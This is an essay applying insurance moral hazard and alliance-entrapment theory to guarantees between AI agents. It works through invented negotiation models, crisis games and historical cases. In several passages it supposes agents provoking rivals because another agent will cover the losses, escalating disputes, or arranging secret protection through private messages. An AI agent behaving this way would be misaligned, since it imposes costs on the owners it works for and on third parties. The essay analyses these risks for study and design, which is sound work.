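# Promises of protection between AI agents and the risk of escalation

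## What is a guarantee between AI agents, and why might it cause escalation?

A guarantee between AI agents is a promise by one agent to defend, compensate or support another that comes into conflict with a third. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and deals with other programs without a person approving each move. States and insurers have made promises of protection for centuries, and people who study these promises worry that someone who expects help when things go wrong may take more risks. The same worry applies when both parties are AI agents.

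Suppose a manufacturer uses a purchasing agent to negotiate for components with a supplier's agent. A third program, the reserve agent, manages the manufacturer's contingency fund and has promised to cover the purchasing agent's losses if the deal collapses. Because of this promise, the purchasing agent bargains harder and asks for a discount it would not otherwise have risked requesting.

The reserve agent is the guarantor here, and the purchasing agent is the protected agent. The supplier's agent is the rival, meaning only that it may come into conflict with the purchasing agent, not that it bears any ill will. The demand for the discount is a provocation, an action that benefits the agent taking it and raises the chance of conflict with a rival. Escalation is a move to a more harmful or less reversible level of conflict, as when the supplier's agent breaks off the talks, then cancels orders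 it had already accepted, then closes the account. Credibility is the probability that others assign to the guarantor keeping its promise, and the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent may well assign different probabilities.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a collapsed deal costs the purchasing agent 200, the discount is worth 20 if the deal survives, and demanding it raises the chance of collapse from 5 to 25 percent. Without cover, keeping quiet costs the agent 10 on average (5 percent of 200). Asking loses it 35 on average, because the expected gain is 15 (75 percent of 20) and the expected cost is 50 (25 percent of 200), so the agent keeps quiet. If the reserve agent covers 160 of the 200, keeping quiet costs the purchasing agent 2 on average and asking earns it 5, so it asks. The reserve agent's expected bill rises from 8 to 40, and the manufacturer, which owns both programs,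 is on average 25 worse off than if the purchasing agent had kept quiet. The guarantee also has to be credible. With these numbers, asking is the better choice only if the purchasing agent puts the chance of being reimbursed above about 78 percent.

### From fire insurance to alliances

Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that someone takes more risks or less care when they do not bear the full consequences. The term predates its use in economics, and Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, traces it to the nineteenth-century fire insurance trade. Insurers used it to mean a combination of bad character and temptation, and claimed they could identify customers who posed this hazard and turn them away.

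Kenneth Arrow introduced the term "moral hazard" to economics in 1963, when he asked why the market left so many medical expenses uninsured. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that full insurance might not be desirable, because people use more medical care when someone else pays for it. In a passage reproduced in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, he attributed this to "rational economic behavior", not "moral perfidy". The cost of one patient's extra treatment falls on everyone else who bought the policy, so the patient has no reason to hold back. Arrow conceded the point in print. Pauly's version is the one that applies to software, because it doesn't require bad character, only a decision-maker that responds to the consequences it bears.

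Moral hazard can arise before or after a loss. In their survey of the theory, *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, Parra and Winter (2023) distinguish the driver who takes less care because a policy will pay for a crash from the patient who, once ill, spends more because a policy pays the bills. The purchasing agent could do both, by provoking the supplier beforehand and buying the most expensive replacement parts afterwards. Parra and Winter explain that moral hazard arises because a policy cannot specify every precaution in advance. No car policy, for example, prescribes how closely the driver must watch the road. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, similarly analysed care that the insurer observes separately from care that it does not.

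A guarantor could in principle read every message that the purchasing software agent sent, and so learn far more about its conduct than a car insurer learns about a driver's. But the guarantor still couldn't tell from the messages whether the discount was fair to ask for.

The standard remedy, known since Arrow's paper, is to leave part of the loss with the insured. In the invented case, the reserve agent would stop the provocation by covering no more than 125 of the 200. However, the purchasing agent would then bear some of the risk that the cover was supposed to remove.

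Baker accepts that insurance affects incentives, but argues that economists exaggerate how much it does so in practice and undervalue what it does for the injured, the sick and the poor. He was writing about welfare, workers' compensation and liability law, where the objection is clearly strong, since a worker whose policy pays for a broken leg still has a broken leg and so has reason to avoid one. It is less clear that the objection applies to the purchasing agent, and theory cannot settle how insurance would affect that agent's incentives. If the agent's whole objective is a figure in an account, a payment into the account can replace everything it stood to lose, and the effect could be stronger than in people. But there could also be no effect, because a language model may not pursue the figure consistently enough to respond to the insurance.

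Insurance is also an incomplete analogy, because a rival can find out about a guarantee and change its plans, while a fire burns the same way whether or not the owner is insured. Rivals can respond to military alliances in the same way. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, treat alliances as insurance contracts, and some treaties resemble insurance policies. In 1656 Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses if France was attacked, and France promised 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return.

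The usual account of this problem comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984), whose *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* describes a choice between supporting an ally and withholding support, with a danger on each side. One is entrapment, in which the protected party's conduct draws the guarantor into a conflict it did not want. The other is abandonment, in which the guarantor fails to honour the guarantee. A firm promise raises the risk of entrapment, because an ally sure of support may become more intransigent and aggressive. A weak promise keeps the ally careful but leaves it afraid of abandonment. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), who restate the dilemma, add that a restrained ally may come to doubt the relationship and leave it.

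This is a dilemma because the guarantor is addressing two audiences, and no single level of commitment suits both. Snyder observed that a vague commitment gives the guarantor more leverage over its ally, while a firm and explicit one gives it more leverage over the adversary. Ideally the guarantor would tell each something different, but diplomatic channels leak. The reserve agent would have the same problem if both negotiators could read its terms, because it could not let the supplier's agent believe the cover was certain while the purchasing agent believed it was doubtful.

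The best-known example is from July 1914. A week after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, the German emperor and his chancellor promised to support Austria-Hungary in whatever it decided to do about Serbia. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July, and within another week Germany was fighting Russia, France and Britain. On one reading, this was moral hazard, because Austria-Hungary took a risk that it would have been very unlikely to take alone.

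Historians disagree about how much weight the assurance deserves. Snyder noted that later scholarship, above all Fritz Fischer's, had presented the war as one that Germany wanted. If so, Germany was not entrapped. Historians also disagree about Britain's part. Luigi Albertini thought that the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, could have averted the war by taking a clear stand one way or the other, but A. J. P. Taylor disagreed. The episode shows what entrapment would look like, but not how much a guarantee adds to the danger, because there is no otherwise identical crisis without a guarantee to compare it with.

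Clear cases from later decades are scarce, at least for the United States. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have found no war in which the United States fought for an ally that its own commitment had emboldened. This is evidence against the more pessimistic versions of the theory, but it is not decisive. The United States tried to write conditions into alliances where it saw a risk of entrapment, so careful drafting may explain the absence of such wars just as well as a weak emboldening effect would.

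### What a guarantee looks like in software

A promise between agents need not involve money or troops. Five forms seem plausible, some closer than others to systems that already exist.

| Form | In the purchasing case | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The reserve agent pays for losses from a collapsed deal | Companies indemnify customers by contract; an agent that grants such cover to another agent on its own authority is hypothetical |
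| Reserved resources | The reserve agent sets aside funds or computing capacity for the purchasing agent alone | Cloud providers and schedulers routinely reserve capacity for particular programs |
| Priority in a queue | A scheduling agent moves the replacement order to the front | Common: Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, can evict low-priority jobs to make room for urgent ones |
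| Retaliation on another's behalf | Other buying agents stop ordering from the supplier | Hypothetical as a promise between agents; the nearest relative is the shared blocklist, which mail servers use to refuse known senders of spam |
| Taking over failed work | A second agent completes the purchase elsewhere | Common: standby servers take over when the main server fails |

The three forms in everyday use (reserved resources, priority and takeover) are guarantees only in a weak sense. An engineer sets them up in advance, usually for programs that belong to one organisation, and they cover crashes and overloads. A standby database does not make the main one more likely to start a conflict, because a database does not choose how much risk to take. But someone who wanted to back an agent in a dispute could already do so with a capacity reservation and a priority setting, and might not think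 of it as a guarantee. It is not known whether deployed agents already exchange promises about conflicts with outsiders.

The difference among the five guarantees that matters most for escalation is whose losses they change. Indemnity, reserved resources, priority and takeover all reduce the protected agent's losses from a conflict and leave the rival's unchanged. Retaliation increases the rival's losses.

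### Escalation without a guarantee

Agents can escalate with nobody behind them, and it would be easy to blame a guarantee for what has another cause.

Conflicting goals alone can cause escalation between AI agents. An essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) imagines two states that deploy AI agents for cyber attack and cyber defence. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive intrusions get it further into the target network, and the defending agent might learn that striking back protects its network better than not responding. Each then gives the other a reason to escalate, although neither has a guarantor. The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires little more than two agents with opposed tasks and the freedom to learn.

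An agent may also bargain hard or retaliate because it imitates the agents around it. SIPRI cites an experiment in which populations of language models developed social conventions without central coordination. The result did not concern hostility, but a habit of tough bargaining could plausibly spread the same way.

Withdrawing the guarantee while holding everything else fixed would help tell these causes apart. An agent that escalates because its goal conflicts with its rival's will carry on as before, and an imitator will keep following its neighbours whether or not anyone protects it. Only an agent that was relying on the guarantee should become more careful. However, if unprotected agents copy a protected one, the guarantee has indirectly caused their escalation too, and comparing protected with unprotected agents in the same market would understate its effect.

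### Two opposed predictions

Most of the literature on alliances predicts that protection makes the protected party bolder. The purchasing agent would demand more because a failed deal would hurt it less, more deals would collapse, and the reserve agent would bear the consequences of disputes it did not want to join.

Benson and his co-authors accept the premise but reach a different conclusion. They argue that a protected party is readier to fight, and that a challenger may leave it alone for that reason. Suppose the supplier's agent was planning to raise its price halfway through the contract, assuming the manufacturer could not afford to walk away. Once it learns of the reserve fund, it may drop the plan. No conflict follows, and the reserve agent pays nothing. Benson and his colleagues call this saving a "deterrence surplus". In their formal crisis game, it appears only if the challenger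 prefers the status quo to a certain fight. They also address the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus's objection that scholars kept blaming moral hazard for wars without explaining why the adversary, facing a bolder opponent, did not back down.

The two predictions concern different moves, so both can be true of the same guarantee. A guarantee to the purchasing agent might lead to more conflicts that start with its demands and fewer that start with the supplier's. The total number of collapsed deals combines both kinds of conflict, so it might hardly change.

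## How does a guarantee change what the protected agent and its rival do?

A guarantee can embolden the protected agent and deter its rival. Simple models show that the balance between these effects depends mainly on how much help the guarantor promises and how much the rival would lose in a fight. The published models concern states and rebel groups, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy, and only if those agents weigh gains against losses fairly consistently.

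### Provocation when someone else pays

In the earlier example, the purchasing agent could only ask for the discount or stay quiet. Usually an agent can also choose how hard to push, and the following model includes that choice. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let a be the amount of provocation, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the agent can manage). Provocation gains the agent b·a. It also brings an expected loss from conflict of L·a²/2, where L measures how costly conflict is. Because of the square, mild provocation costs almost nothing and strong provocation costs a lot. The guarantor pays a share s of the loss, which leaves the protected agent with

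b·a − (1 − s)·L·a²/2

The agent raises a until a little more provocation would cost it as much as it gains. Each extra unit gains it b and costs it (1 − s)·L·a, so its best choice is

a = b / ((1 − s)·L)

or 1 if the formula gives a larger number. With b = 2 and L = 10, the results are as follows.

| Share of the loss the guarantor pays | Provocation | Protected agent's payoff | Guarantor's expected bill | Joint payoff |
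|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 |

More cover always helps the protected agent, but the guarantor loses more than the agent gains. At half cover, their combined net gain from the provocation is zero for any b and L, provided the agent is not already provoking as much as it can.

A guarantor that set its budget from past losses would set aside far too little. Without cover, the expected loss from conflict is 0.2, so the guarantor would budget 0.16 to pay 80 percent of it. But the cover makes the agent provoke five times as much, and because the loss grows with the square of the provocation, the guarantor's expected payout is 4, which is 25 times its budget. Charging a flat fee would not reduce the provocation, because the agent pays the same fee however much it provokes. There is also no fee that both sides would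 accept, because 80 percent cover is worth 0.8 to the agent and costs the guarantor 4.

The square affects how much provocation increases, but not the direction of the change. If the expected loss rose in proportion to *a*, the agent would jump from no provocation to the maximum at some level of cover, much as the purchasing agent switches from silence to asking.

The model understates the benefits of guarantees in two ways. First, it assumes the protected agent is indifferent to risk, so it leaves out the benefit of being spared a large, unlikely loss, which is the main reason people buy insurance. Second, the rival makes no decisions and provocation leads to losses at a fixed rate, so a guarantee cannot deter the rival.

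### Why didn't the rival back down?

Rauchhaus's objection applies to this kind of passive rival. Moral hazard can explain why one side became more willing to fight, but not why the other side fought instead of backing down.

Bílková (2012), in *Some Caution, Please*, makes a similar point about humanitarian intervention, in which outside states use force to protect people from their own government. Insurance involves an insurer and a customer, but intervention also involves the government that the rebels provoke, whose reaction helps determine whether mass violence takes place.

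She compares two cases from the Balkans. In Kosovo, ethnic Albanian rebels fought the Yugoslav government, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. Ethnic Albanians in neighbouring Macedonia then took up arms too, by her account hoping to provoke a violent response and force NATO to step in, but neither mass killing nor a NATO campaign followed. She attributes the difference partly to the Macedonian government's greater reluctance to use force at home. Macedonia's close ties with NATO countries may also explain it, since they made help for the rebels less likely from the start. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, and scholars still disagree about who provoked whom in Kosovo.

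### A game in which the rival moves first

In the 2014 article by Benson and colleagues, the rival (the "challenger") moves first, deciding whether to threaten the protected agent (the "target"). If it does, the protected agent decides whether to give in or fight. In the purchasing case, the supplier's agent might threaten to stop deliveries unless it gets a higher price, and fighting would mean refusing and accepting the breakdown.

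| What happens | Rival's payoff | Protected agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival makes no threat | 0 | 1 |
| The rival threatens and the protected agent gives in | x | 1 − x |
| The rival threatens and the protected agent fights | p − k | 1 − p − c + θ |

Here x is the rival's demand, p is the rival's chance of winning a fight, and k is the rival's cost of fighting. The protected agent's cost of fighting is c, and θ is the aid the guarantor has promised to give if there is a fight. The protected agent knows c when it has to decide, but the rival knows only how likely each value of c is.

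The protected agent fights if that leaves it better off than giving in, which means that 1 − p − c + θ must be greater than 1 − x. Rearranged, it fights when

c < x − p + θ

Without a promise, the protected agent fights only if its cost of fighting, c, is below x − p. The promise adds θ to that limit, so the agent enters some fights it would otherwise have avoided, which is the moral hazard. The guarantor can see that a fight took place but can't tell whether the agent would have fought without the promise, because c is private.

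The rival works out the chance that the protected agent will fight, which depends on θ, and compares the expected result of a threat with the 0 it gets from doing nothing. If q is the chance of a fight, it threatens when

q·(p − k) + (1 − q)·x > 0

In this game, the promised aid does not directly change the rival's payoffs or reduce its chance of winning. The guarantee deters the rival only through moral hazard, by making the protected agent more likely to fight.

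In this example, the rival demands x = 0.5 and has a p = 0.3 chance of winning, and every value of c between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The table gives the results of a single crisis for two possible rivals, one that would lose 0.4 by fighting and one that would lose 0.2.

| Rival's cost k | Promised aid θ | Rival's expected payoff from a threat | Does it threaten? | Chance of a fight | Guarantor's expected bill | Joint payoff of guarantor and protected agent |
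|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.38 | Yes | 20% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.20 | Yes | 50% | 0.15 | 0.475 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | −0.01 | No | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.42 | Yes | 20% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.16 | Yes | 85% | 0.55 | 0.31 |

With the higher-cost rival, fighting at first becomes more common as the promised aid rises from zero, because the rival keeps making threats and the protected agent resists more of them. The chance of a fight reaches about 83 percent when the aid is just below 0.633. Above that point, the rival no longer gains from making threats, so it stops, and fighting drops to zero. A high enough chance of a fight is sufficient to deter the rival, as Benson and colleagues note in an earlier manuscript. Making the protected agent certain to fight would take aid of 0.8.

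A small increase in promised aid can therefore greatly raise or lower the risk of a fight, depending on the starting level. Raising the aid from 0 to 0.3 more than doubles the chance of a fight, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.65 prevents fighting altogether. A cautious guarantor that promised a middling amount of aid would get more conflict than one that promised nothing.

When a fight subtracts only 0.2 from the rival's payoff, the rival still gains 0.1 on average even if a fight is certain, so no amount of aid will deter it. The promise of 0.65 that brought peace with the other rival leads to fights in 85 percent of crises with this one, so the guarantor would have to know which rival it faced.

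This also answers Rauchhaus. Backing down is one of the rival's options, and the game shows when the rival will choose it. A rival that threatens anyway either does well enough out of a fight not to mind one or is gambling that the protected agent will give in. The rival facing a promise of 0.3 is gambling. It loses 0.1 on average in the half of cases that lead to a fight, but gains 0.5 in the other half.

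### Which guarantees would agents agree to?

So far we have taken the size of the promise as given. Benson and colleagues also ask what two parties would promise each other if they bargained over it. Both face the same rival, which may confront either one. They take turns making offers until they agree or a crisis interrupts them, and neither knows in advance how much it would lose in a fight.

Suppose the rival would threaten either of two agents if that agent stood alone, but would rather do nothing than face a certain fight with either. The two agents then agree at once on promises large enough to prevent every threat. The guarantor loses nothing by making a promise of that size, since it never has to honor it. A smaller promise would fail to deter the rival, and the guarantor would lose something in every fight. So a guarantor considering a smaller promise would do better to increase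 it. In the provocation model, by contrast, every increase in protection made the pair worse off until the protected agent was provoking the rival as much as it could.

In the example, an agent without a guarantee gives in 80 percent of the time and keeps 0.5, and it fights 20 percent of the time and gets 0.6 on average. It therefore expects to end a crisis with 0.52. With a promise that deters the rival, it keeps the full 1. The deterrence surplus is the difference, 0.48.

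Only 0.10 of this surplus is a saving for all three parties together, from avoiding the waste of a fight. The other 0.38 is what the rival would have gained by threatening, and it now stays with the protected agent. Whether that 0.38 is a benefit depends on who had the better claim to it. A supplier that asks for a higher price because its own costs have risen may deserve some of it, but the guarantee would help the buyer refuse.

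If the rival would profit from a fight that is certain to happen with either party, the prediction is instead that the two parties promise each other nothing. Suppose a protected agent keeps 0.5 if it gives in and gets 0.3 if it fights without aid, after subtracting the 0.4 it loses by fighting. A promise of 0.3 raises its payoff from fighting to 0.6, so it fights and gains 0.1. The guarantor loses 0.3, so the two together lose 0.2. Every promise leads to some such fights and prevents none, so no exchange of promises can leave both parties better off.

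On this account, well-informed agents that bargain for their own benefit would never reach the bottom row of the table, where fights break out in 85 percent of crises. Agents could still reach it if the guarantor overestimates how much the rival would lose by fighting, or if the person who sets up the guarantee doesn't pay for it. An engineer who reserves computing capacity for an agent, for example, may never work out how the rival will respond.

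The most worrying case is the mixed one, where the rival can be deterred from attacking one party but not the other. Benson and his colleagues show that the party that can be made safe always gets a promise large enough to deter the rival. The exposed party gives up nothing by making this promise, because nobody will ever call on it. In return, it asks for help with its own fights, which does place a burden on the safe party.

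They see this pattern in the Franco-Russian alliance of 1893. Russia believed that even a nominal alliance with France would deter Germany from attacking it. Neither government thought the alliance would be as effective at preventing a war between Germany and France. Russia also feared that it might encourage such a war over Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken from France in 1871. Yet Russia promised France 700,000 to 800,000 troops, about half its army. Snyder had found it puzzling that the terms favoured France, which seemed to need the alliance more. The model explains the terms as Russia offering troops in return for its own security. This explanation is plausible, but the model was not built to be tested on this one case, and nobody can measure the losses Germany expected from a war.

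The numerical example shows how such a bargain could increase fighting overall. Suppose the rival's cost is 0.4 against one agent and 0.2 against the other, and it is equally likely to confront either. Without guarantees, 20 percent of crises lead to a fight. With them, the first agent is safe and is willing to promise the second up to 0.6. If it promised that much, the second agent would fight in 80 percent of its crises, and the share of all crises that lead to a fight would double to 40 percent. If it promised only 0.2, the total would stay at 20 percent. The outcome depends on the bargaining, particularly on who makes the first offer when a crisis is likely to cut the talks short.

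### When the help is something other than money

Aid in the basic game works like cash, since the protected agent gains as much as the guarantor gives up. Benson and colleagues also consider help that improves the protected agent's chance of winning, which can be worth more to that agent than the guarantor gives up. In that case, two agents may gain by backing each other even if they can't deter the rival, because effective help that takes little to give makes up for the extra fighting.

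The difference could matter for software agents. A guarantor with idle computing capacity gives up little by lending it, and that capacity might be valuable to an agent trying to replace a supplier quickly. Agents would then have a reason to support each other in conflicts that neither could prevent, and the prediction that they will avoid useless guarantees would no longer hold.

Retaliation instead raises the rival's cost k. The protected agent's rule for when to fight does not contain k, so a promise to punish the rival does not by itself make the agent bolder in this game. But it may not deter the rival much either. If the guarantor retaliates only when there is a fight, and the protected agent receives no other aid, the agent fights just 20 percent of the time and the rival can usually expect to get away with a threat. With the same x and p as before, k would have to exceed 2.3 to deter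 the rival. Aid of 0.3 lowers that threshold to 0.8, because the agent resists more often. Punishing every threat, whether or not a fight follows, would require a much smaller penalty. Just over 0.38 would be enough to deter the rival whose k is 0.4.

### More fighting does not always mean more harm

A rival may also adjust how heavily it arms. In *Do Humanitarian Interventions Help Humanity?*, Auger, Chang and Sanders (2017) model a government and a rebel group that each decide how heavily to arm. Each side's chance of victory equals its share of the total arms, and casualties on both sides rise with that total. An outside power can protect one side by reducing the casualties that side suffers from a given amount of fighting.

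Suppose victory is worth 100, each unit of arms costs 1, and every unit on either side causes casualties worth 2 to each side. Without protection, the two sides each acquire about 8.3 units and each suffer casualties worth about 33. If the outside power halves the casualties that the rebels suffer per unit of arms, the rebels increase their arms to 12 and the government reduces its own slightly, to 8, so the total rises by a fifth.

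This is moral hazard, and the rival has not backed down in any useful sense. Yet protection reduces total casualties from about 67 to 60, while shifting some of the harm to the rival. The rebels' casualties fall to 20, and those of the rival, the government side, rise to 40.

That result depends on the formulas for victory and casualties, and other models give different results. Auger and his co-authors cite work by Andrew Kydd and Scott Straus, who found that intervention reduces the harm to people if the outside power is strong and neutral enough. The outside power in the example above is not neutral. The number of conflicts that follow a guarantee is also not enough to judge it by, because an agent with a reserve fund might have more disputes and lose less in each of them, while its suppliers lose more.

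### What the crisis game leaves out

The crisis game assumes that everyone knows about the promise and believes it. Benson and colleagues chose this deliberately, because fears about moral hazard are greatest when nobody doubts that help will come. But the result is sensitive to small doubts. If the protected agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the guarantor will pay, a promise of 0.65 is worth only 0.585 to it. That is below the threshold of 0.633, so the rival with a cost of 0.4 makes its threat, and the agent fights about 79 percent of the time. (Whether AI agents keep such promises is a separate question.)

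A secret promise is worse because it makes the protected agent just as bold but does not deter the rival. The rival, unaware of the promise, expects the agent to fight only 20 percent of the time and goes ahead. The agent, counting on the aid, fights 85 percent of the time. Agents that arrange protection through private messages could easily end up in this position without intending to.

The rival's demand is also fixed, so it must ask for 0.5 or nothing, whereas a supplier's agent could ask for a smaller price rise. If the promised aid is 0.65, a rival that cut its demand to 0.275 would find threats worthwhile again, and 62.5 percent of them would lead to a fight. A guarantee can still deter threats of every size, but the guarantor would have to promise aid of about 0.77, which is more than the original example suggests.

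The game also has only one crisis, and both sides know how strong the rival is. When the parties meet again, the rival has a reason to hide its weakness. *Third-Party Intervention in Conflicts and the Indirect Samaritan's Dilemma* (2009) models two periods in which the third party knows its ally's strength but not the rival's. The rival may pretend to be stronger than it is to discourage the third party from helping, and the prospect of help can make the conflict worse. So the guarantor can't simply infer from the rival's behaviour which row of the table applies. Repeated dealings could also help, since a guarantor might learn to recognise an agent that keeps getting into fights, but the one-crisis game leaves that out too.

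The crisis game's most serious omission is that the protected agent can only respond to a threat and never starts a conflict. Benson's *Constructing International Security* describes a broader danger, that a firm commitment may encourage a protected state to provoke its adversary in the hope of winning concessions such as territory. The provocation model at the start includes this behaviour, and adding it to the crisis game changes the game's predictions.

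The two can be combined by letting the protected agent first take something worth d from the rival. The rival then gets −d instead of 0 from doing nothing, and everything else stays the same. With a cost of 0.4 and promised aid of 0.65, the rival expects −0.01 from a threat. If the protected agent takes 0.02, the rival does better by threatening, and 85 percent of threats lead to a fight. With more aid, the agent can take slightly more without provoking a threat. Once the aid reaches 0.8, the agent always fights and a threat gives the rival −0.1, so the rival will tolerate losing up to 0.1. If the agent takes more than that, no promise of aid can deter the rival from making a threat.

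The protected agent might stop before reaching that limit, but in some cases it would want the fight. With promised aid of 0.65, it gets 1.35 − c from fighting and 1 from being left alone, so it prefers to fight whenever its cost, c, is below 0.35. It is like the owner of a car insured for more than it is worth. In the original game this preference does no harm, because the agent cannot start a conflict. If the agent can provoke its rival, however, the guarantor must provide the 0.65 in the resulting fight unless the guarantee excludes conflicts that the agent caused.

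## Which terms keep a protected party from provoking others?

A guarantor can exclude conflicts that the protected agent caused, leave both sides unsure whether help will come, or promise less help. All three terms restrain the protected agent by making it bear more of the losses from a conflict. They can also make the guarantee look weaker to a rival, and some reduce deterrence much more than others.

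### Excluding conflicts that the protected agent started

A conduct condition withdraws cover if the protected agent caused the conflict. The provocation model shows when such a condition works. With b = 2 and L = 10 as before, covering half the loss unconditionally doubled provocation from 0.2 to 0.4. Suppose the guarantor now pays half the loss only if the amount of provocation, a, is at most 0.2, the level the agent would choose without cover.

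An agent that complies chooses 0.2. It gains 0.4 and bears half of an expected loss of 0.2, so it ends up with 0.3. Breaking the condition pays better if nobody notices. Let d be the probability that the guarantor detects a breach and refuses to pay. An agent that breaks the condition expects cover of 0.5(1 − d) instead of 0.5, and the level of provocation that suits it best leaves it with

0.2 / (1 − 0.5(1 − d))

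This is 0.4 if the guarantor never detects a breach and 0.2 if it always does. When d is one third, it equals the 0.3 from complying, so the condition holds only if the guarantor detects at least one breach in three. When the condition holds, the guarantor's expected loss falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

More generous cover requires better detection. If the guarantor pays a share s of the loss, it must detect breaches with a probability of at least s/(1 + s), which is 44 percent for 80 percent cover and 50 percent for full cover. The requirement rises slowly because an agent with more cover also loses more if the guarantor detects a breach and refuses to pay. A guarantor that also punished breaches in another way, such as by ending the relationship, could detect fewer of them.

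The guarantor may also wrongly refuse to pay an agent that behaved well. If this happens 20 percent of the time, complying is worth only 0.28, and the guarantor then has to detect 43 percent of real breaches. The condition is useless if the guarantor can't tell good conduct from bad. If it refuses half of all claims at random, the agent in effect has unconditional cover of 25 percent, and it provokes at 0.27. A strict rule therefore restrains the agent only if the guarantor can find out who started the conflict.

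In principle, a conduct condition need not weaken deterrence, because a rival that threatens a blameless agent still faces the full promised aid. But deterrence can fail if the guarantor sometimes withdraws its cover by mistake. In the crisis game, a promise of 0.65 was only just enough to deter the rival that would lose 0.4 by fighting, so a 3 percent chance that the protected agent wrongly loses its cover is enough for the threats to resume. A guarantor that promised 0.8 could be wrong in about a fifth of cases and still deter this rival. The rival also has a reason to make the protected agent look guilty, which the game does not model.

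Some governments deliberately omit the condition when they think an ally can deter an enemy only if it is free to strike first, or even to provoke (Benson, Bentley and Ray 2013, *Ally provocateur*).

### Leaving both sides in doubt

A guarantor that doubts it could establish who started a conflict may prefer to keep its promise vague. In 1954 Mao Zedong's forces began shelling Quemoy, an island close to the Chinese coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. The United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but left open whether it would defend Quemoy and the other offshore islands. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called this policy "deterrence by uncertainty". Officials in Washington feared that Chiang could use a firm promise to draw the United States into a war on the mainland. Benson explains that it was hard to assign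 blame because skirmishes both started from the offshore islands and targeted them.

The economist Thomas Schelling thought the loophole weakened the American threat. Benson replies that such criticism leaves out the loophole's effect on the protected state, which becomes more careful when it doubts that help will come.

Both points are right if the two sides share a doubt about the promise, because a doubtful promise then works like a smaller one. If each side thinks there is an even chance that the guarantor will honour a promise of 0.65, the rival makes its threat and the agent fights in 52.5 percent of crises. In the provocation model, an even chance of half cover reduces provocation from 0.4 to 0.27. Ambiguity can add a benefit only if the two sides react to it differently or the guarantor can't credibly promise more.

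Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour studied a guarantor that can't credibly promise more. They introduced their three-player crisis game in 2003, and *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) works through a numerical version. The rival decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the protected party gives in or holds firm. If the protected party holds firm, the guarantor decides whether to support it. If the guarantor supports it, the rival can back down or fight. If the guarantor stands aside, the protected party must give in, but it can also leave the alliance.

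| How the crisis ends | Rival | Protected party | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival makes no demand | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| The protected party gives in at once | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| The guarantor gives support and the rival backs down | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The guarantor gives support and the rival fights | 1 if determined, −1 if hesitant | 4 | 1 |
| The guarantor stands aside and the protected party stays | 6 | 0 | 2 |
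| The guarantor stands aside and the protected party leaves | 8 | 1 if disloyal, −1 if loyal | 0 |

The rival is either determined, meaning it would rather fight than back down, or hesitant. The protected party is either loyal, meaning it stays even if the guarantor deserts it, or disloyal. Each knows its own type, but nobody else does.

The guarantor would rather let its partner lose the dispute (2) than fight (1), but would rather fight than have the partner leave (0). If it is sure that the rival will fight, support is worth 1 and standing aside is worth 2 times the chance that the partner stays. The guarantor therefore supports a partner that is at least as likely to leave as to stay. The rival foresees this and makes no demand, since a demand would get it 1 or 0 instead of 4. A firm commitment is credible here because the partner can credibly threaten to leave.

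If the partner is less likely to leave, nobody would believe a promise to support it every time. The guarantor does best by supporting its partner some of the time, which Zagare and Kilgour call a straddle strategy. When the chance of disloyalty is just under one half, the guarantor gives support half the time. A determined rival that meets resistance then gets 1 if the guarantor steps in and 7 on average if it doesn't. That averages 4, the same as the rival gets from doing nothing. If the protected party gives in, the rival gets 10. On average, the rival does no worse by making the demand than by doing nothing, so it always makes the demand.

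A hesitant rival averages slightly less against resistance, 3.5, so the straddle can deter it. But with these payoffs, it does so reliably only if the chance of disloyalty is between about 46 and 50 percent. Below that range, the protected party gives in often enough that hesitant rivals start making demands too. Other payoffs would change this range, but a straddle fails against determined rivals throughout the game. Zagare and Kilgour classify Germany in 1914 as a determined rival, and on their account this is why British ambiguity did not hold it back.

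According to *Alignment Patterns, Crisis Bargaining, and Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2003), the protected party's threat to leave the alliance can dissuade a rival that is willing to fight but has only a moderate amount to gain. But the same threat may make a rival with a great deal to gain more inclined to make a demand, partly because it wants the alliance to break up.

*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a more recent model of American policy on Taiwan, reaches a much more favourable conclusion about ambiguity. The moral hazard in the model is that Taiwan spends less on its own defence if it is sure of American protection. The model uses Daniel Ellsberg's sense of ambiguity, in which nobody can say what the odds are, unlike those of a coin toss. People who dislike this kind of uncertainty tend to plan for the worst. The same vague policy therefore deters China as if the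 United States were certain to fight, while Taiwan prepares as if the United States were certain to stay out.

This would let the guarantor send each audience a different message, which Snyder thought leaks would prevent. But it works only if both sides are pessimistic. If both were optimistic, the rival would expect no help to come and the protected party would expect help, the same combination that makes a secret promise dangerous. If each side settled on a single probability, ambiguity would again work like a smaller promise.

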